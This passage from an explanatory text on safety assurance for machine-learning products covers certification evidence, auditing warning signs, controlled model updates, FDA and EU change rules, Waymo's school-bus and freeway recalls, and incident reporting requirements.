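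In May 2023 the Cour de cassation confirmed that TÜV had breached its duties, but it overturned part of the 2021 ruling. The appeal court had held TÜV responsible for implants from April 2001 onwards, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the auditors could first have noticed the missing purchases in November 2004. The case went to another appeal court, in Lyon, whose judgments can be appealed, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case*. French criminal courts had meanwhile found that TÜV was a victim of PIP's fraud, which is compatible with TÜV having breached its own duties.

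EU medical device law has since become stricter. Notified bodies must test samples during unannounced audits. For the highest-risk devices, they must also check, where appropriate, that the amount of material a manufacturer bought matches the number of devices it made.

An auditor can check the training log of a model against the computing bills. If the log shows 12 training runs of about 100 processor-hours each, the bills should total roughly 1,200 hours. A bill for 9,000 hours suggests that many runs are missing from the log, perhaps including runs with bad results. The auditor can also buy a finished product and compare the hash of its model with the hash in the test report. This would reveal a swapped model in minutes, if the maker lets the auditor read the file from the device.

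### Does certification reduce failures?

The PIP case shows that certification can fail, but not whether certified companies do better on average. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Those that adopted ISO 9001 were far more likely to stay in business than similar companies that didn't. An earlier version of the paper also reports that injury rates fell slightly at the adopters, but total injury costs did not. These were injuries to workers, so the results are weak evidence about product safety.

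*The Influence of ISO 9000 Certification on Process Compliance* (2015) is more relevant because it uses FDA inspections of medical device factories. Factories that were certified while the standard was still spreading followed required processes significantly better than matched factories without a certificate. This may not hold for a company that seeks certification today because its customers require it. The inspections also measured how well factories followed procedures, not how often their devices failed.

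Selection is the main difficulty in all such studies. Suppose half of all factories are careful and have two injuries a year per 100 workers, while the other half are careless and have four. If 80% of the careful factories and 20% of the careless ones get certified, certified factories will average 2.4 injuries and the rest 3.6. Certification will appear to cut injuries by a third, although it has no effect in this example.

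Matching helps only if researchers can measure what makes the careful factories different. They can match factories by size and industry, but rarely by how seriously managers take complaints. *Shedding light on causation between ISO 9001 and improved business performance* (Dick, Heras and Casadesús, 2008) concludes that selection may explain a substantial part of the link between certification and business results. A better test would follow factories that got certified only because a large customer suddenly required it, and compare them with similar factories whose customers didn't.

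Recalls are even harder to interpret, because a company with a good complaints process may discover more faults and recall more products than one that ignores its customers. American device makers must also have a QMS by law, so researchers can't compare them with makers that don't need one. Overall, the studies offer modest evidence that certified companies follow their procedures.

### Warning signs for an assessor

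An assessor with two days can't repeat the maker's work, but can look for records that contradict each other. Most of these contradictions can have an innocent explanation, so they are reasons to ask for more evidence rather than to reject the product at once.

| Warning sign | Record that shows it | Innocent explanation to check |
|---|---|---|
| Developers reused test data | Access log for the verification data; a search for matching images in the training set | Someone opened the files only to back them up |
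| The operating domain is narrower than the sales claims | The assurance case next to the brochure, website and user manual | The brochure describes a later version |
| There are no failed tests on file | Complete test log, including deleted and repeated runs | The maker files failures in a separate system |
| Approvals are dated after release | Signature times next to the release time in the version system | An emergency procedure allowed it |
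| The tested model isn't the one on sale | Hash in the test report next to the hash from a purchased unit | An approved change, with its own tests |
| Computing bills don't match the training log | Invoices next to the list of runs | Another project used the same account |
| Only average scores are available | Test results for each condition in the operating domain | The results exist, but the summary left them out |
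| Corrective actions close within hours | Dates of the fix and of the later check that it worked | The entry was a duplicate |
| The hazard list never changes | Its version history next to complaints from users | Reviewers checked it and recorded why it was still complete |

A test record with no failures is one of the more suspicious signs an assessor can find. If a team runs 200 independent tests and each has a 98% chance of passing the first time, the chance that all of them do is less than 2%. An assessor should ask to see a test that failed and what the team did next. If nobody can produce one, the team has probably been discarding failures or writing tests that are too easy.

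The gap between the operating domain and the sales claims is often the easiest to find, because the sales claims are public. If the assurance case limits the stop-sign detector to 40 mph and visibility of at least 350 metres, but an advertisement shows the car stopping by itself on a foggy country road, customers will trust the advertisement. The maker then has to change the advertisement or produce evidence that the detector works in fog.

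An assessor can check every date and hash instead of relying on a sample. If 20 of 400 approvals came after release, an assessor who checks 20 at random will miss all the late ones about 35% of the time. A short script can compare all 400 approval times with the release times, as long as the assessor gets the data directly from the version system and not from a spreadsheet the maker prepared for the visit.

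## Changing the model after release and acting on failures in use

Assessors judge one version of a product, and the maker will probably want to replace that version within months, perhaps to support a new camera or to fix a failure that customers reported. Much of the evidence in the assurance case will then be about a model that the product no longer uses.

### Updating the sign detector

Suppose the supplier of the sign detector hears that it often misses the new LED speed limit signs, which flicker on camera. The supplier could handle the update in seven steps:

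1. Write down the reason for the change and what would count as success, such as missing no more than 5% of LED signs instead of 20%.
2. Go through the hazard list and ask what the change could affect, including functions that use the detector's output but aren't changing themselves.
3. Mark every claim in the assurance case whose evidence came from the old model.
4. Collect images and retrain, under the same controls as the first time.
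5. Compare the old and new versions on the same test data, overall and for each group that matters for safety.
6. Release the new version in stages, with written conditions for stopping.
7. Keep a tested way back to the old version.

The third step largely determines the cost. Test cars drove the 59,914 approaches with the old detector, so the results don't support a claim about the new one. The supplier can replay the recordings through the new detector, which works fairly well because a detector's output doesn't change what the camera sees until the car brakes. But if developers also use the recordings to choose between versions, the chosen version's measured error rate tends to be too low. If 20 equally good candidates each miss 5% of 1,000 test signs on average, and their errors are independent, the luckiest will miss about 37 signs instead of 50. Some of the test data should therefore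 be new for each update.

For the fifth step, the supplier tests both versions on 10,000 signs:

| Group | Test signs | Missed by old version | Missed by new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs at night | 400 | 8 | 20 |
| Stop signs by day | 1,600 | 16 | 14 |
| LED speed limit signs | 1,000 | 200 | 50 |
| All other signs | 7,000 | 140 | 126 |
| Total | 10,000 | 364 | 210 |

The update raises the share of signs that the detector finds from 96.4% to 97.9% and meets its target for LED signs. But it also raises the share of stop signs that the detector misses at night from 2% to 5%.

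Twelve extra misses could be due to chance, so the supplier compares the versions sign by sign. The new version found three of the eight night-time stop signs that the old one had missed, but it missed 15 that the old one had found. If the versions were equally good, a split of at least 15 to 3 against the new one would occur only about 0.4% of the time. The supplier rejects the update and then discovers that the developers had replaced night images in the training set with images of LED signs to keep the set at its old size.

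With only 40 night-time stop signs in the test, the same decline would have meant about one miss becoming two, and nobody would have been concerned. But checking more groups also produces more false leads. If the supplier compares 40 groups and investigates every difference that chance would produce 5% of the time, it can expect two false leads from a harmless update. The supplier should use the hazard analysis to decide in advance in which groups a decline can block a release.

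The repaired version goes first to 500 cars that each drive 40 miles a day. At 200 stop signs per 1,000 miles, these cars pass 28,000 stop signs a week, so a detector right at the limit of one miss in 20,000 would miss 1.4 of them on average. The supplier decides to stop the release if the cars miss five or more in a week. A detector at the limit has a 1.4% chance of triggering this rule, one that is twice as bad has a 15% chance, and one that is ten times worse will almost certainly trigger it. A staged release is therefore good protection against a disastrous update but not against a moderately bad one. It also requires a way to count misses, such as a map of known stop signs, and cars that drive in the conditions that matter, since a first stage in Arizona in June provides no evidence about snow.

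Rollback to the earlier detector needs testing because the rest of the car may also have changed. For example, if the update also renumbered the sign classes, the old detector's class numbers would no longer match those in the object database.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

A maker of medical devices normally needs the FDA's permission again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For a model that the maker retrains twice a year, this could mean two applications a year. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA review future changes together with the device. The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025 and recommends that a plan contain three parts:

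- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for developing, validating and releasing them
- an assessment of their impact.

The guidance covers 510(k) clearance, premarket approval and De Novo, a route for devices with no equivalent on the market. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without submitting a new application for each one.

The description of each change must be specific enough to test. "Improve the model" is too vague, but "retrain on more scans from the supported scanners, without changing the inputs" could work. The protocol covers data, retraining, evaluation and release. In the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

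The plan covers only the changes it describes, and it generally doesn't cover changes to the device's intended use. If a retrained model fails the plan's limits, the maker can't lower the limits and release it anyway. Correcting a spelling mistake on the screen doesn't require a plan, because it doesn't need the FDA's permission.

A short plan for a detector of liver tumours might look like this:

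| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Description | Retrain at most twice a year on new CT scans from the four supported scanner brands; same inputs, outputs and users |
| Protocol: data | Test on 400 scans with a confirmed tumour, 100 from each brand, and 800 without one; use only hospitals that supplied no training scans; replace at least half of the test scans for each update |
| Protocol: retraining | Same type of model and same training code; log every run |
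| Protocol: acceptance | Finds at least 372 of the 400 tumours and at least 88 of the 100 for each brand; wrongly marks at most 80 of the 800 other scans; for each brand, misses at most three more tumours than the first authorised version |
| Protocol: release | Five hospitals for four weeks, then the rest; each hospital can return to the old version within an hour |
| Impact assessment | Main risk: a gain on common scanners hides a loss on a rare one; the limits for each brand reduce this risk |
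| Outside the plan | Children, MRI scans, other organs, use without a radiologist, lower acceptance limits |

The number 372 was calculated so that a model that finds only 90% of tumours has less than a 3% chance of reaching it, while one that finds 95% has about a 97% chance. The limit for each brand is weaker because it rests on 100 tumours. A model that finds only 85% of tumours on one brand would still pass that brand's limit about a quarter of the time. A maker that considers this too risky needs more scans from that brand.

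Comparing each update with the first authorised version prevents a slow decline. If each update could instead miss three more tumours in every 100 for each brand than the update before it, five updates could add 15 misses per 100, unless the limit of 88 stopped them first. It is unclear how many makers use such plans, so there is little evidence yet on whether they lead to better updates.

The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction. It requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change after sale that the provider didn't plan in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alters the intended purpose. A provider can therefore avoid repeated assessments by planning its changes and describing them in the technical documentation, and a plan written for the FDA would be a good start. The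 definition is awkward for unplanned changes, because a provider often can't tell whether a retrained model still complies until it tests the model. The provider should therefore test before deciding whether a new assessment is needed.

Vehicle rules focus on how car makers manage updates. Under UN Regulation 156, a car maker needs a certificate for its software update management system. The maker must check whether each update affects anything covered by the car's type approval and, if so, ask the authority to extend the approval or grant a new one. If an update fails or is interrupted, the car must be able to restore the previous version or reach a safe state. The US has no equivalent approval step, but a car maker must recall an update that turns out to contain a safety defect.

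### Noticing that the model is getting worse

Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) note in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* that a model's performance can decline while processor and memory use on the computer running it look normal. They reviewed 44 studies and found that many proposed designs or prototypes, but fewer evaluated them in realistic production settings.

Changes in the input are the easiest to monitor, because nobody needs to know the correct answers. If a hospital updates its scanners and the images become brighter, the maker of a tumour detector can notice the same day. The change is only a reason to investigate, since the detector may still work well. Some failures also occur without any change in the input, such as when a road authority gives an existing sign a new meaning.

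Measuring a model's actual performance requires correct answers, which may arrive late or never. Suppose a hospital scans 1,000 patients a month, of whom 50 have a tumour. The tumour detector misses five of these and wrongly marks 90 other scans, leaving 865 unmarked. The five patients may come back a year later or go to another hospital. The maker could pay a radiologist to re-read 200 of the unmarked scans, but this would find only about one missed tumour on average. If a scanner update doubled the misses, the radiologist would find about two, and the difference could easily be chance. If 20 hospitals had the same update and the radiologist re-read 200 scans from each, the total would rise from about 23 to about 46, and the maker could be fairly sure that something had changed.

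Complaints may arrive sooner, but they include only what people notice and bother to report. Near misses are more common than accidents, and a product can often record them itself. For example, a car could log each time its driver brakes hard at a mapped stop sign that the detector hasn't reported.

The maker also has to decide how unusual a measurement must be to raise an alarm. If it checks 30 measures a day and sets each threshold so that chance alone exceeds it 1% of the time, it will get about 110 false alarms a year. At four hours each, they will take 440 hours of work. Thresholds that chance exceeds only 0.1% of the time would reduce the false alarms to about 11 a year, but a real shift of two standard deviations in one measure would then take about seven days to detect on average, instead of fewer than three. That delay might be fine for image brightness, but for missed tumours, faster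 detection is probably worth the extra false alarms.

### Waymo's school bus recall

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta stopped for one, then drove around the front of it, close to children who were getting off. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought there had probably been other incidents.

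Bus drivers in Austin, Texas, hadn't reported any Waymo vehicles illegally passing their buses. After the news from Atlanta, the school district checked video from its bus cameras and found 20 violations since August, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*.

Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form it filed to recall the software. The cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The feature hadn't caused this behaviour until a new release changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way, and made the car drive on. This example shows why the hazard review in the second step has to include functions that nobody is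 changing.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo widely deploys the release of 20 August |
| 22 September | First known incident, which Waymo's field monitoring picks up |
| October | Engineers identify the cause |
| 30 October | A safety committee decides to send out a fix outside the normal schedule |
| 5–17 November | All affected cars receive the fix |
| 2 December | Waymo's safety board decides on a recall |
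| 10 December | Waymo files the recall for 3,067 vehicles |

The remedy stopped the software from prioritizing moving out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that a lawyer for the Austin school district complained of five more violations that occurred after Waymo said in a letter of 5 November that updates were in place. Some of those cars may not have received the fix yet, since the rollout took until 17 November.

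NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. The car then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers passed the same bus. A fix to the car's priorities couldn't have prevented this incident, because the car had stopped and the assistant gave the wrong answer.

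Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, doubts that the stated cause fits the earlier incidents either. The recall describes cars that were "stopped or stopping", but in many of the videos the car doesn't visibly stop or even slow down. If Koopman is right, there was at least one more cause, perhaps a failure to recognise the bus or its signals.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). This doesn't show that the fix made things worse, because even if the weekly number of incidents had halved on 17 November, the 17 weeks up to mid-March would still contain slightly more of them than the eight weeks before. NHTSA is keeping the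 total confidential, so outsiders can't calculate the rate. Waymo replied that it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). That is encouraging, but citations depend on cameras and police, and schools close for much of the summer.

### Was it good corrective action?

Waymo did parts of this well. Its own monitoring recorded the first known incident, its engineers traced the behaviour to a particular release, and every affected car had the fix within 18 days of the decision. Few car makers could update a whole fleet that quickly, but the task was easier for Waymo because, unlike most of them, it owns all its cars.

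Waymo was less careful about limiting the danger in the meantime. The Austin school district asked it to stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, NHTSA official Topka (2025) asked on 24 November whether Waymo had done so or planned to. Waymo declined, according to Koopman, and pointed out that its cars had far fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers did. This argument has some merit, because passengers who can't get a robotaxi may travel in a more dangerous car. Koopman replies that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent driver in each specific situation, not just on average. Koopman has the stronger case here, since Waymo had less disruptive options than a complete stop. School districts publish the places and times of bus stops, so the cars could have avoided those streets for a few minutes while serving most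 of their passengers.

Koopman also compares violation rates in Austin, where the city's cameras caught 24 violations by a local fleet of about 200 Waymos, or 12 per 100 cars, against roughly one per 100 for other cars. The comparison is unfair to Waymo because NHTSA's figures imply that each Waymo drives about 1,000 miles a week, perhaps four times as much as an ordinary car. Adjusting for mileage would reduce the gap from twelvefold to threefold, but a careful and competent driver wouldn't have three times the violation rate of other cars.

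The weakest part was the check that the fix had worked. In the recall form, Waymo mentions successful validation before the release but no check afterwards. If the cars had been illegally passing one stopped school bus in 500, Waymo would need about 15,000 encounters without a violation to support, with 95% confidence, a new rate below one in 5,000. Counting citations isn't enough, because the count leaves out the encounters that went well. A week before Waymo filed the recall, NHTSA asked in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. It also asked about the role of remote assistants, one of whom gave the wrong answer in Austin six weeks later.

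Corrective action should also include looking for the same kind of cause elsewhere. In April and May 2026, 13 Waymo vehicles drove into freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes this to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The first cause resembles the school bus fault, in which the software also put a reasonable goal ahead of a more important one. The resemblance is a good reason to review every place where the software ranks one goal above another, though it doesn't prove a common origin.

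This time Waymo limited the danger by restricting freeway driving while it looked for the causes. It began updating the cars on 16 June and started to return to freeways on 25 June. But *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. California banned Waymo from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide. It has now recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles over closed lanes, and again over failures to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane incidents.

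In both the school bus and the freeway cases, Waymo fixed a fault quickly and then treated the problem as solved too early. A supplier of a sign detector could make the same mistake with far less publicity, because stop signs don't have cameras to record cars that fail to stop.

### Reporting serious incidents

Makers have to report some failures to the authorities, and the rules differ in what counts.

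| Rules | What the maker reports | Deadline after learning of it |
|---|---|---|
| EU medical device law | Incidents that caused, or might have caused, death or serious harm to health | 15 days; 10 for a death or unexpected serious decline in health; 2 for a serious public health threat |
| US medical device rules | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause them if they happened again | 30 days; 5 working days if urgent action is necessary |
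| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure |
| NHTSA's standing order on automated driving | Certain crashes | 5 days for the more serious ones |

For medical devices, the AI Act requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, because device law already covers other incidents. The maker of a tumour detector would report a missed cancer under device law, but might have to report under the AI Act if the detector worked so much worse for one ethnic group that it broke discrimination law.

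On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who had run across the street near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo told the regulator the same day and sent the required report five days later, according to NHTSA (2026). The car in Atlanta hit nobody, so the standing order did not require a report, and the regulator learned about the incident from the media. A maker that investigates only the incidents it must legally report will miss warnings that come without anyone being hurt.

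Under the AI Act, a provider must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes of a failure. This could delay an urgent fix. The provider should first save a copy of the model, its settings and the logs, then inform the authorities, and then release the fix. Saving the copy takes minutes if the provider already keeps these together as one version.

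### Reopening the safety work

A failure in use is evidence that something in the hazard list, the data requirements or the argument was wrong or missing. Nirujan and colleagues found that existing tools rarely connect warning signals from a running model with its development records and with the people responsible for it. A team can make this connection by hand, by asking the same questions after every serious failure. For the school buses, the answers might be as follows:

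| Document | Question | Possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard list | In what other ways could the car pass a loading bus? | Add unrecognised signals, wrong answers from remote assistants, and conflicts between the car's goals |
| Data requirements | Did the tests include situations like this one? | Require approaches from the front, from behind and from side streets, with other cars driving past the bus |
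| Assurance case | Which claims did the failure contradict? | Reopen the claim that asking a person makes the decision safe, and every claim that relied on it |

The change to the assurance case means that the maker also needs a limit on the assistants' errors, and tests to support it. If the assistants answer the cars' queries about 1,000 stopped buses a week and wrongly say that one in 200 isn't active, the cars will illegally pass five buses a week, however good the software is. To test the assistants, the maker could insert recorded scenes with known answers into their normal work, as the supplier did with its labellers. It could also change the design so that a "No" from an assistant isn't enough for the car to pass when its own cameras detect flashing red lights.

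The team should then ask whether the product can stay in use while this work goes on. A claim in an assurance case is open when it lacks evidence, even if it had evidence previously. If the open claim is that the car stops for school buses, the maker can keep its cars away from the buses until it has new evidence.
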